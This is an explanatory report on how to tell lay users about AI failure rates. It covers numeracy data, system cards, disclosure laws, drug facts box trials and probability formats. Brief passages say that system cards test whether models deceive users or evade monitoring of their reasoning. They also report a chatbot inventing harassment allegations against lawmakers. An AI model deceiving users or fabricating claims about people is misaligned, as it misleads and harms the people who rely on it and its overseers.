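# Behavior Summaries of AI Systems for Lay Users: How to Communicate Failure Rates and Limitations

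## What is a behavior summary, and what are users of AI told about failures today?

A behavior summary is a short account of what an AI system does, how often it fails and in which situations. It is written for lay users, people who use an AI system without having studied machine learning or the statistics of testing. Food packets and medicine leaflets already give people compact information of this kind. Google's *Model Cards*, a web page on how the company documents its AI models, draws a similar comparison and works through the example of a program that recognizes a dog's breed in a photograph.

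Suppose a company sells such a program as a phone app. A line on the screen such as "This app can make mistakes" is a disclaimer, a generic warning that doesn't include failure rates or the situations in which the app fails. The developer may also publish a model card, a technical document on the model's tests, uses and limits. Google's hypothetical card for the dog program describes the model as a convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition) that outputs the breed and a box around the dog. An explanation of a single answer might point to the ears as the reason for "beagle", but it covers only that photograph and doesn't help the user judge the answer for the next one.

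A behavior summary describes how the app performs over many photographs. The owner of the app would learn from it how often the app gets the breed wrong, and whether errors are more common when the dog is far away, half hidden or at an odd angle to the camera. Google suggests that a model card could also cover the effects of those conditions, so the two documents can overlap. They differ in length and intended reader.

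A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases. The set of cases is called the reference class. The cases may be answers, conversations or users, and the same errors give a different rate for each.

A summary needs to describe when a system fails as well as how often, as some invented figures for the dog app show. Testers run 1,000 photographs through the app and get 60 wrong answers, a failure rate of 6%. The whole dog is visible in 900 of the photographs, and the app gets 36 of those wrong (4%). The dog is partly hidden in the other 100, and the app gets 24 of those wrong (24%). The overall rate of 6% is correct, but it does not match the rate for either kind of photograph. A user who knows both rates can double-check the 100 photographs of partly hidden dogs and catch 24 of the 60 errors. A user who knows only the overall rate would have to check 400 photographs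 at random to expect to catch as many. A user who has only the disclaimer cannot tell whether checking is worthwhile.

Reliance is what people do with a system's answer, such as accepting what the app says or looking the breed up elsewhere, while trust is their attitude toward the system. The two often go together, but someone in a hurry may copy an answer from a chatbot they distrust, and someone who thinks highly of a chatbot may still check its answers. The aim of a behavior summary is calibrated reliance, which means following the system where it is likely to be right and overriding it where it is likely to be wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. A summary can therefore succeed while lowering people's trust in the product, or raise their trust without improving their reliance. This makes a survey that asks only how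 much people trust a system weak evidence of whether a summary works.

### Reading a number and knowing what it amounts to

A reader who remembers "6%" has verbatim understanding, which is knowledge of the exact number. Gist understanding is knowing what the number means in practice. The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and judgment by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. For the dog app, the gist might be "good enough to satisfy curiosity, too unreliable for a form at the vet's". To get the gist, the reader also needs to know what the consequences of an error would be, how well a person or a rival app does on the same photographs, and whether the test photographs resemble their own. Without this information, someone can read and remember the number correctly but still not know how to act on it.

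Test scores for AI models have the same gap. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a website that collects such scores from across the industry, includes a guide for the general public that starts with a student who reports scoring 95% on an exam. Even a correctly calculated score doesn't answer the guide's follow-up questions, which are whether the exam was easy, who marked it, whether another sitting would give a similar result, and whether the exam covered the topics the listener cares about.

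Many readers also struggle with arithmetic. The main evidence is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, conducts every ten years. The latest round, in 2022–23, covered adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that on average 25% of adults scored in the lowest two of six numeracy levels, with 16% at Level 1 and 9% below it. The combined share ranged from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile.

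The descriptions of the levels are more useful to a writer of summaries than the headline share. Adults at Level 1 can work with whole numbers, decimals and common percentages, as long as the content is explicit and comes with little text and few distractions. The OECD describes adults below Level 1 as having an elementary sense of whole numbers and being able to solve one-step problems from pictures or simply structured information. So most readers can probably understand a bare "6%", though the lowest 9% may not.

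The split by type of photograph is harder because it involves three rates over three different totals. It looks closer to Level 2, which covers multi-step calculations and simple charts, or to Level 3, where tasks have several conditions at once. More than half of adults score at Level 2 or lower. A sceptical reader of a test score has to judge whether a set of data supports a claim, and that skill appears only in the description of Level 5, which fewer than 2% of adults reach.

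Replacing the numbers with prose is only a partial solution, because 26% of adults score at or below Level 1 in literacy. Many of these adults also have low numeracy, but not all. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults on average, and 37% in the United States, are low in at least one of the two skills. The real audience may have somewhat weaker skills than these figures suggest, because the survey leaves out people over 65, and those between 55 and 65 already score below younger adults. The survey also measures general skills and didn't test anyone on a notice about an AI product, so it gives a rough upper limit on the skills a writer can assume but doesn't predict how well a particular summary will work.

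### What developers publish, and what appears on the screen

The large AI developers publish a great deal about how their systems fail, mostly in system cards, which resemble model cards but cover a whole product and are usually much longer. The card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026, has 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card. The commentary's author routinely reads every such card but admits to skipping parts of this one. The card for the next version, Fable 5.1, has more than 200 pages according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. On the OECD's scale, reading long, dense texts that run over many pages requires Level 4 literacy, and about 12% of adults score that high.

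Length would matter less if the pages a lay user needs were easy to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It starts on page 19, and the next chapter starts on page 20. Its one subsection covers performance in cases that users had flagged. The error rate in conversations that users have complained about differs from the chance that an ordinary answer is wrong, and a reader who missed the heading could easily mistake one for the other.

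Much of the remaining space covers resistance to misuse, whether the model obeys restrictions or deceives users, and whether people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for the successor model, has brief opening sections and then turns to biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities and the model's ability to improve AI systems. These subjects are serious, but they concern what the model could do to the world, and someone deciding whether to believe its answer about a tax deadline needs different information.

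Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with an executive summary, the part a layperson would most likely read. Many of its findings are comparisons with earlier models. For instance, the share of harmless responses to single requests was "slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's", mainly on requests about illegal substances. An engineer deciding whether to switch models can use that comparison, but a lay user doesn't learn how much lower the share was and may never have used the earlier model.

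These documents do contain statements that would help lay users, but in places where no lay user would look. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November card, quotes a passage on "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cites papers that are only loosely related to the question, and it overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anyone who asks a chatbot to help with a literature review would want to know this. The passage is close to a limitation disclosure, a statement of the specific conditions under which a system fails, but it gives no failure rate. It appears in the card's assessment of biological threats, while the findings on honesty are, according to Mowshowitz's outline, in section 6.5.5.

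Model cards are written for a different audience, so none of this is a lapse by the companies that publish them. Google describes current model cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers", who can use them to build applications that avoid a model's weaknesses or to inform end users of them. This leaves whoever builds the application to inform the public, and for a chat assistant that is often the company that made the model.

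Chat products show users a disclaimer at most. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that ChatGPT already displays a notice that its output may be inaccurate, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has its warning in the terms of service rather than on the page where people type. Users who want to know more about how far to rely on an answer have to turn to a document the length of a book.

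There have been a few attempts at something in between. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace call existing cards "largely inscrutable for laypeople" and propose short plain-language versions for policymakers. As a demonstration, they rewrite part of the card for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Meta described an "auto-regressive language model" with an "optimized transformer architecture", and they instead explain that the model uses mathematical functions to predict how pieces of text relate to one another. The new wording is easier to understand, but it still describes how the model works and doesn't tell readers how often it gets things wrong. Their template has entries for performance and known limitations, but the demonstration does not fill them in.

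In another example from Brooks and colleagues, the card for a popular image model gives a warning instead of an available figure. The model was trained on a public collection of pictures and captions from the nonprofit LAION, and the card warns that harmful content may remain even after automatic filtering. It omits the result of LAION's own check of its filtering method on 3,000 picture-and-caption pairs, in which the method correctly tagged four of the twelve harmful items. Twelve items are far too few for a precise rate, but reporting that the method missed eight of them would have given readers a much better idea of how well it worked than the warning did.

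EvalEval describes its cards as a nutrition label for test results. For each model, the site shows who ran the tests, whether others could repeat them, whether they covered safety and fairness, and whether the scores allow a fair comparison with other models. It does not give an overall grade or name a best model, but shows how well documented the evidence is. One of its most prominent figures is a percentage, such as "36% documented", which readers could easily mistake for a score for the model. The site helps people to doubt a headline, but it does not tell them which of a model's answers to check.

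### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, one of two articles on transparency that affect users, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires marks on AI-generated content, labels on deepfakes, and notices to people whose emotions or biometric traits a system analyzes. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reported in August that these duties now bind both providers and deployers, the organizations that use an AI system. The duties all concern what the user is looking at or talking to, not how well the system performs.

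Article 13 comes much closer to a behavior summary. It requires instructions for use that state a system's level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. But it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because people ask it important questions. The instructions also go to the deployer, so an employer who buys a screening tool would receive the accuracy figures, but the applicants would not. A private person who uses AI at home does not count as a deployer under the Act.

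Article 13 also does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated to October 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules this year, partly because the technical standards that firms would follow were not ready. One of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October.

In the United States, the states have acted first, mainly on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the twelve laws that states had passed by September. All twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is communicating with an AI system, not a human. Some require it once at the start, and others require repeated or persistent notices in long conversations. Eleven make exceptions for chatbots that serve business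 purposes or other narrow functions. Several forbid providers to let a chatbot pose as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends the ban to dietitians and attorneys, among others. These bans bear on performance indirectly, because they remove one reason for undue confidence, but users still learn nothing about how good the advice is.

Later laws have concentrated on children. In October, New York banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, including chatbots that pretend to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California went further on testing with a September law that requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These requirements should produce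 information about failures, but the audit is meant to establish whether the developer complies with the law, not to inform parents.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of any generative AI system to display a notice on the user interface that its outputs "may be inaccurate". The penalty would have been up to $1,000 per violation, with each user who wasn't shown the notice counted separately. The bill arose from a failure in 2024, when Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York state lawmakers, including Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill. The legislature passed it almost unanimously. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*, the attorney David Stauss expected it to become the first law of its kind in the country.

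Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026, after trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against it. Campbell quotes her objection to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She also thought the bill might breach federal free speech protections, because it would have covered artistic and expressive output not intended as fact. New York therefore has no general rule that chatbots must carry a warning about errors. It can fine a company for failing to disclose that a companion chatbot is a machine, by up to $15,000 a day according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

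| Rule | What the user learns from it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: interaction with AI | That they are dealing with an AI system | Has applied since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): marks on generated content | That a machine produced the content | Has applied since August 2, 2026; since December 2 for certain systems already on the market before August |
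| EU AI Act, Article 13: instructions for high-risk systems | Nothing directly; the deployer receives accuracy figures and limits | Applies from December 2, 2027, and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Companion chatbot laws in New York, California and Hawaii | That they are talking to an AI system | In force |
| Companion chatbot laws in nine other states | That they are talking to an AI system | Take effect in 2027 |
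| New York law on companion features for minors | No performance information; it bans features, including pretending to be human | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| New York bill on inaccurate output | That outputs may be inaccurate | Governor vetoed it on November 20, 2026 |

Article 13 is the only rule in the table that requires disclosure of a failure rate or of the situations in which failures occur, and it does not reach lay users. The vetoed notice would have had the same wording for a system that errs in one answer out of ten and for one that errs in one out of ten thousand. It also would not have singled out questions about named people, the kind Meta's chatbot had gotten wrong. Vanel hopes to work out a compromise with the governor's office when the legislature returns in 2027. He told Campbell he hoped that he and the governor agree that some sort of disclosure is important, and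 that he can talk to her if they disagree on "the how".

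## What did the drug facts box show about summaries for the public?

Patients faced the problem of the 300-page document long before AI users did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its reviews of the trials behind each drug approval, but these reviews typically run to hundreds of pages, and most people see advertisements instead. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report in *The Drug Facts Box* that only 13% of the advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any figure for how well the drug worked. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, designed the drug facts box to fill that gap. It is a one-page table that gives the chance of each benefit and harm with and without a drug. Researchers have tested it on the public in several randomized trials.

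### What is in the box

A drug facts box covers one use of one drug and specifies who that use is for. Schwartz and Woloshin's example covers Abilify, an antipsychotic, for adults whose major depression persists even though they already take an antidepressant. Abilify has other approved uses, and each would need its own box.

The main part of the Abilify box is a table with one column for patients who took the drug and one for patients who took a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Over six weeks, patients on Abilify improved by 3 points more than patients on placebo, on a scale of 60, and an additional 11% had what the trials defined as a clinically important response. The same table shows the harms. Akathisia, a severe restlessness, developed in 25% of patients on Abilify and 4% on placebo, and an additional 4% of patients on Abilify gained substantial weight. The box also lists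 a small increase in suicidal thoughts among young adults and uncommon but life-threatening side effects. Abilify's magazine advertisement gave no figures for the benefit and listed akathisia among mild complaints such as headache and nausea.

The boxes that the Dartmouth team tested in 2009 also named alternative treatments and gave the year the FDA approved the drug, according to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*. From the year, readers can tell how long the drug has been in use, and so how much time rare harms have had to come to light. Schwartz and Woloshin's slides, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, give the example of Tysabri, a promising new drug that left the market quickly after two users developed an unexpected and often fatal disease.

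The placebo column keeps readers from crediting the drug with improvements that would have happened anyway. The public radio station WMRA (2014) reported that, in the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, people with insomnia took 30 minutes to fall asleep with the drug and 45 with a placebo. A reader who saw only the 30 minutes would have to guess how long falling asleep would have taken without the drug. Someone who guessed two hours would think Lunesta saved 90 minutes, which is six times the real difference of 15.

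The second column also makes it harder to exaggerate a drug's benefit with a correct number. An advertisement for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, claimed that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". This was true, since the risk had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years, but the difference was 1.3 percentage points. Readers who see both rates know how large the risk was without the drug.

### Choosing between two drugs

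Before testing whether the box improved decisions, the researchers tested whether people could read it. In an earlier article also called *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2007) described giving 274 people a table on tamoxifen, which some women take to prevent breast cancer. The table had nine rows and two columns and came without instructions. Of the participants, 89% could find the share of women on tamoxifen who got a blood clot, which only required locating the right cell. Fewer, 71%, could work out the difference in breast cancer rates between the two columns. Most participants came from the alumni of a public lecture series on medicine or from a center for shared medical decisions, so the general public would probably do somewhat worse.

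The two trials that made the box well known followed in 2009. Participants were aged 35 to 70, answered by mail, and all received advertisements for two drugs, with real data under invented names. One group's advertisements included the usual "brief summary", the page of risks and side effects that accompanies US drug advertising. The other group's advertisements had a drug facts box instead.

In the first trial, 231 adults compared two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly superior. Of those given the drug facts box, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those given the brief summary. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the box group recognized that this drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the other group.

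The second trial had 219 participants and covered two drugs that lower the risk of heart attack and death. With the box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack. In the control group, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. If a drug prevents a heart attack in 1 of every 100 users, that means believing it prevents one in at least 10 of them. The control group had just read a full page about the drug's risks, but it contained nothing that could correct an overestimate of the benefits.

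Part of that high opinion may come from FDA approval itself. The FDA requires evidence that a drug works but sets no minimum for how well. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% of respondents in a later national trial by Schwartz and Woloshin believed the agency approves only "extremely effective" drugs. The trial, with 2,944 adults, tested whether a few sentences about what was not yet known would change people's choices.

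In one pair of drugs, the first had been shown to reduce heart attacks, while the second had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about and doesn't always predict it. The first drug was chosen by 59% of people who got no explanation of this and 71% of those who did. The other pair was an older drug and an equally effective, newly approved one. An explanation that the safety of new drugs is less certain raised the share choosing the older drug from 34% to 53%.

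Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the researchers' conclusion that nondirective explanations, which leave the choice to the reader, worked as well as directive ones. A summary can therefore state an uncertainty plainly without telling readers what to do about it. Still, 47% of people who received an explanation did not choose the older drug.

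The choices in this trial were hypothetical, a limitation that Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) mentions. Participants in the 2009 trials weren't choosing their own medicine either. Schwartz and Woloshin also declare that they founded and own shares in Informulary, a company that produces drug facts boxes, so tests by other researchers are more valuable than usual.

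### Was it the table or the facts in it?

The drug facts box and the brief summary compared in the 2009 trials differed in both format and content. The box was a table that included figures on benefit, while the brief summary was dense text without them. Participants who read the box may have done better only because it contained the answers. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now raised this objection in its report on the trials and replied that giving people the answers is the purpose of a fact box. That is a fair defense of the box as a policy, but it doesn't help someone who already has the facts decide how to present them.

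Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, compared the two formats in an experiment. Of the eleven earlier experiments they found on fact boxes, nine used convenience samples, none specified its statistical tests in advance, and all favored the box. Such uniform results made them suspect that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, so they registered their own hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

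The participants were 2,305 adults in the United Kingdom, matched to the census. Each read about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults, either in a fact box or in short, clear prose with the same content. With the information still in view, they answered twelve questions, such as how many out of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum. Fact box readers got 79.6% right and prose readers got 69.7% right, a difference of a little over one question in twelve.

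The standardized effect was d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. This means the average reader of the table scored higher than roughly 65% of the readers of the prose. The advantage appeared for both treatments and at every level of education. It was perhaps largest among people with the weakest numeracy, but the sample was too small to be sure.

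About six weeks later, 1,666 of the participants answered the questions again from memory. The table group got 29.8% right and the prose group 27.7% (d = 0.12). Almost nobody in either group could recall an exact number, and the average on the four questions that asked for one was about 0.1 correct answers. When the participants then saw the same material again, the table group got 77.5% right and the prose group 65.4%.

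The table did not change what people decided. At first reading, 63.4% of the table group and 61.3% of the prose group would have recommended the treatment to a relative, and the groups did not differ in trust or in how well informed they felt. At the follow-up, the shares were 65.4% and 58.5%, but the planned test of whether the format had changed people's decisions over time found no effect. This does not count against the table. Both groups had the same facts, and both treatments had benefits and harms with no clearly right choice, so a format that pushed people toward one answer would have informed them poorly.

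Most of the improvement in the original trials probably came from the facts rather than the table. In 2009, adding both raised the share of people who knew the size of a benefit by 63 percentage points. In 2020, changing only the format raised the average score by 10 points. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison is rough. A company would gain very little by putting its existing disclaimer into a table.

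About 8% of the 1,519 participants who left comments wrote about the sample size, and many of them objected that 100 or 1,000 patients were too few. They had mistaken "out of 100" for the number of people in the study, when it was only a common scale for results from a larger number. Others complained, unprompted, that the material named no source. The survey company had left out the source line by accident.

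### Why US regulators did not require the box

The FDA began to consider the box before the 2009 trials appeared. In 2007 and 2008, a few of its medical reviewers worked with Schwartz and Woloshin to draft boxes for approved drugs. The reviewers liked the idea but found it hard to produce a useful and accurate box for drugs with several uses, many trials or complicated dosing. *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, the agency's final report to Congress, says that FDA managers declined to go further in 2008 because they knew too little about whether boxes improved decisions.

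The agency's Risk Communication Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, took a more favorable view in February 2009. It wanted to replace the leaflets that patients receive at the pharmacy, sometimes three overlapping packets for one prescription. Pink Sheet's *FDA Poised To Overhaul Distribution Of Consumer Medical Information* (2009) reports that the committee endorsed a single document in the format of a drug facts box. Members also voted that the FDA should test such documents rigorously and set standards for how well they must work for the people who receive them.

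Accounts differ on what the committee had approved. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Give It to Me Straight!* (2011) describes a unanimous vote for boxes in print advertising and promotional labeling. The FDA maintains that the recommendation concerned pharmacy leaflets and that the committee meant the box as a "conceptual standard" in need of further work. The distinction became important in 2010, when Congress considered the boxes for advertisements. Section 3507 of that year's health care law, *Presentation of Prescription Drug Benefit and Risk Information*, required the health secretary to determine whether adding standardized summaries with numbers, "such as a table or drug facts box", to advertisements and promotional labeling would improve decisions. If so, the secretary had to propose regulations.

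In March 2011 the government asked for at least three more years of research. Woloshin told Pharmaceutical Executive that he was "completely baffled". Baruch Fischhoff, who had chaired the committee in 2009, doubted that new studies would give results different enough to justify the delay. But when the committee met again that November, its members spent much of the time identifying gaps in the evidence. They liked the concept but worried that risks differ between groups of patients, according to Pink Sheet's *"Drug Facts" Box Not Ready For Prime Time, FDA Advisory Cmte. Says*.

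The FDA's own studies mostly supported the box. In one, 5,068 people with heartburn each saw one of twenty advertisements for a fictitious drug and could look back at it while answering questions. Of those whose advertisement gave frequencies and percentages, 75% to 89% could report a given figure correctly, compared with 0% to 23% of those whose advertisement gave no numbers. Adding the difference between drug and placebo, or words such as "more people had heartburn relief", brought no further improvement. In another study, adding the results for placebo appeared to help both consumers and physicians recall information about a drug.

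In a third FDA study, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol read identical information about a drug's risks, but some read that the drug was highly effective and others that it was much less so. Those who read about the more effective drug generally thought it was also less risky. A high accuracy figure for an AI system might similarly make its errors seem harmless, although the study did not test software.

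The FDA nevertheless decided against a rule. It reasoned that a standardized format would have to suit all promotional material for all prescription drugs, which was not feasible for drugs with several uses or conflicting trials. It added that picking the largest or most recent trial could give a skewed picture. The agency conceded in its report that the format might work for a drug with a single use and straightforward trial data, and it did not dispute the evidence on comprehension. Section 3507 does not require one format for every product, and a rule limited to the simpler drugs would have avoided much of the difficulty.

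Work on the pharmacy leaflet continued separately. The FDA first proposed mandatory patient labeling in 1980, but the Reagan administration withdrew the rule (Citeline, *US Patient Medical Information Rule*). *FDA proposes long-awaited patient medication information rule* (Al-Faruque, 2023) dates the latest attempt to May 30, 2023. Under that proposal, manufacturers would write a one-page document called Patient Medication Information, and pharmacists would hand it out once the FDA approved it. The FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)* describes a page of essential information and basic directions for use, but mentions no table of outcomes with and without the drug.

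Public comments on the proposal closed in November 2023, and the FDA has not issued a final rule. The older Medication Guides remain in force for drugs with serious side effects, and in January 2026 the agency invited comments on the paperwork they involve, according to PolicyRisk's *Drug Warning Labels* (2026). Schwartz and Woloshin complained that these guides don't discuss a drug's benefit at all and don't say how often side effects occur. Wang, Davis and colleagues, including Woloshin, write in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) that patients still frequently overestimate the benefits of medicines and underestimate their harms.

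### What carries over to AI

Of these findings, the advantage of a table applies most easily to AI summaries. Brick and colleagues found it for two quite different treatments, and reading a table doesn't seem specific to medicine, though they caution that they tested only medical topics. Their memory test suggests that a summary should remain easy to access. A user who sees failure rates only once, when signing up, will probably have forgotten them by the time a doubtful answer appears.

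The comparison column is just as useful for AI but harder to fill. The dog app from the earlier example gets 6% of photographs wrong. That is a real help if owners get 30% of the same photographs wrong, but it has little practical use if they get only 2% wrong. Drug trials have a standard comparison in the placebo. A person without a chatbot might search the web, ask a friend or pay a professional, and each alternative would give different figures for the comparison column. Someone would also have to test the alternative on the same cases as the chatbot.

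The comparison column can be hard to fill for drugs too. Wang and colleagues report that approval trials usually omit comparisons with established care. The share of approvals based only on single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the new drug, rose from about 4% in 1995–1997 to 17% in 2015–2017. Single-arm trials provide no data for the comparison column, so a summary based on one should state that no comparison exists.

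The explanations of uncertainty also have close counterparts in AI summaries. A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome for anyone whose task differs from the test, and a model that came out last month has a short track record. Any summary could fit a sentence on each. The drug experiment makes this worth trying, but it can't show how much such sentences would affect which chatbot people choose.

The evidence behind the box is much harder to reproduce for a chatbot. The Abilify box combines results from two identical six-week trials of one drug for one condition, and the FDA had already examined the data. A chatbot has thousands of uses, from tax questions to recipes. A single failure rate for all of them would be about as informative as a single success rate for a drug across every disease that doctors prescribe it for. The figures would also go out of date faster, because developers replace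 their models every few months, while a drug's ingredients stay the same.

A footnote in the FDA's report suggests a way to reduce the problem. An advertisement covers a whole product, but a pharmacy leaflet goes to one patient, so its content could depend on that patient's condition. An app that only identifies dogs is like a drug with a single use, so one box would be enough. A general chatbot could show people who ask a medical question its record on such questions, if someone has measured it.

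## Should a failure rate be written as a percentage, a frequency or a word?

If an app gets 6 in every 100 photographs wrong, a writer can report this as "6%", "6 in 100" or a word such as "occasionally". Guides for health writers often recommend the frequency. PIF's *Communicating benefits, risks and uncertainties* (2023), a British guide to patient information, recommends "natural frequencies rather than percentages" and gives "10 in 100" as an example.

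This advice conflates two claims. The first is that people understand a single probability better as a count. The second is that counts help people combine several probabilities, for example to work out how likely a patient with a positive test result is to be ill. "10 in 100" is relevant only to the first claim because it is a frequency format, a probability written as a count out of a total. The second claim concerns natural frequencies, which are linked counts from one population, such as how many people are ill, how many of them test positive, and how many healthy people also test positive.

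In 2011, confusion over the term "natural frequencies" made two publications seem to contradict each other. A review from Cochrane, a network that summarizes medical evidence, concluded that people understand natural frequencies better than probabilities. Woloshin and Schwartz, who designed the drug facts box, concluded from a trial that natural frequencies were not the best format. In *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who introduced the term with Ulrich Hoffrage, traced the conflict to the definitions. He pointed out that the trial had tested only simple counts, such as 20 in every 1,000 people getting diarrhea, so both results can be right.

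### A single failure rate

In Woloshin and Schwartz's trial, according to NEJM Clinician, nearly 3,000 US adults each saw tables of drug benefits and harms in one of five formats: percentages, counts out of 1,000, counts with a denominator that varied to keep the numerator above 1, or percentages alongside either kind of count. Participants who saw percentages alone did best on the 18 questions that followed, but average scores were all between 13 and 14, so the advantage was small.

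This is one of the more credible results in Making Numbers Meaningful, a large review of experiments on health numbers. The reviewers searched for experiments published through 2020 that showed patients or the public the same health figures in two or more formats, and found 316 articles on probabilities. They split each study into "findings", each covering one comparison of formats, one task and one outcome. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that compares percentages, bar charts and grids of icons on three outcomes, which would count as nine findings.

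Two experts rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10. They considered the sample, the statistics and whether the comparison was fair. The reviewers then graded the evidence on each question, as Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, explain:

- Strong evidence requires at least two findings that agree almost entirely, with at least one of high credibility.
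- Moderate evidence comes from findings of middling credibility that agree, or from better ones that agree less well.
- Weak evidence is a single finding of high credibility, or several middling ones of which only a small majority show an effect.
- Evidence is insufficient if the credible findings are too few or point in opposite directions.

A grade describes how sure the reviewers are, so a strong grade can go with a small effect or none. "Insufficient" means that nobody knows yet. Most of the evidence on reading, remembering, comparing and calculating with single probabilities was weak or insufficient. The review also covered only numbers about health. Reading "6 in 100" is much the same task whatever the number counts, so the results on reading probably apply to AI better than those on worry or on willingness to take a drug.

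The reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to show whether people find and remember percentages or counts more easily, because the findings conflict. Woloshin and Schwartz's trial and one less credible finding favor percentages, another finding slightly favors counts, and another shows no difference. Results for calculation are also mixed, with some experiments favoring percentages, one favoring counts and several finding no difference.

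A few studies outside the review's tally give some support to counts. Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, gave 227 adults in Berlin a fact box on antibiotics for bronchitis that used counts, percentages or bar charts. The three groups understood it about equally well. With percentages, people with less schooling did worse on exact numbers than people with more schooling, but with counts they did about the same. The gap was small, and few people with little schooling took part. The researchers also called their simple counts natural frequencies.

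Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, favored counts for presenting the effect of cholesterol-lowering statins. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From numerical to empathy*, asked 60 health professionals what guaranteed sum of money they would value as much as a gamble. Their answers were least biased when the odds appeared as "X in 100". This result is weak support for using counts in a notice to the public, since the participants had all passed a numeracy test and the task measured how they valued bets.

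There is better evidence on whether the format changes how large a risk seems. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a set of recommendations from 14 experts, mentioned some evidence that counts make a risk look bigger than the equivalent percentage. The later review found strong evidence that counts do not have this effect. Five of its six findings showed no difference, and the sixth also compared a table with running text, which could explain its result.

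So "6% of photographs" and "6 out of 100 photographs" are both acceptable for the dog app. Printing both is unlikely to help, since Woloshin and Schwartz's participants did no better when shown both. Percentages might be better when readers need to compare two rates, because Trevena and colleagues thought one number slightly easier to compare than two. Either format needs to include the reference class (here, photographs), which "a 6% chance of error" leaves out.

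### "1 in X", unequal totals and decimals

The "1 in X" format is the exception to this tolerance. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that "1 in 20" seems a bigger risk than "5 in 100" or "5%", though all three are equal. Sixteen of the 22 findings show this effect, which the reviewers grade as strong evidence. They also report moderate evidence that this format makes people more inclined to act.

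The "1 in X" format can also make risks harder to compare, because the larger number stands for the smaller risk. The dog app's failure rates of 4% and 24% would become "1 in 25" and "about 1 in 4", and a hurried reader could easily take the 25 for the worse result. The evidence for this problem is weak. Two credible findings show that people are worse at picking the larger of two risks in this format, but two others show no difference. Trevena and colleagues still advise against using "1 in X" for any task, yet PIF's model for a statistic to put next to a word like "rare" is "1 in 100 people".

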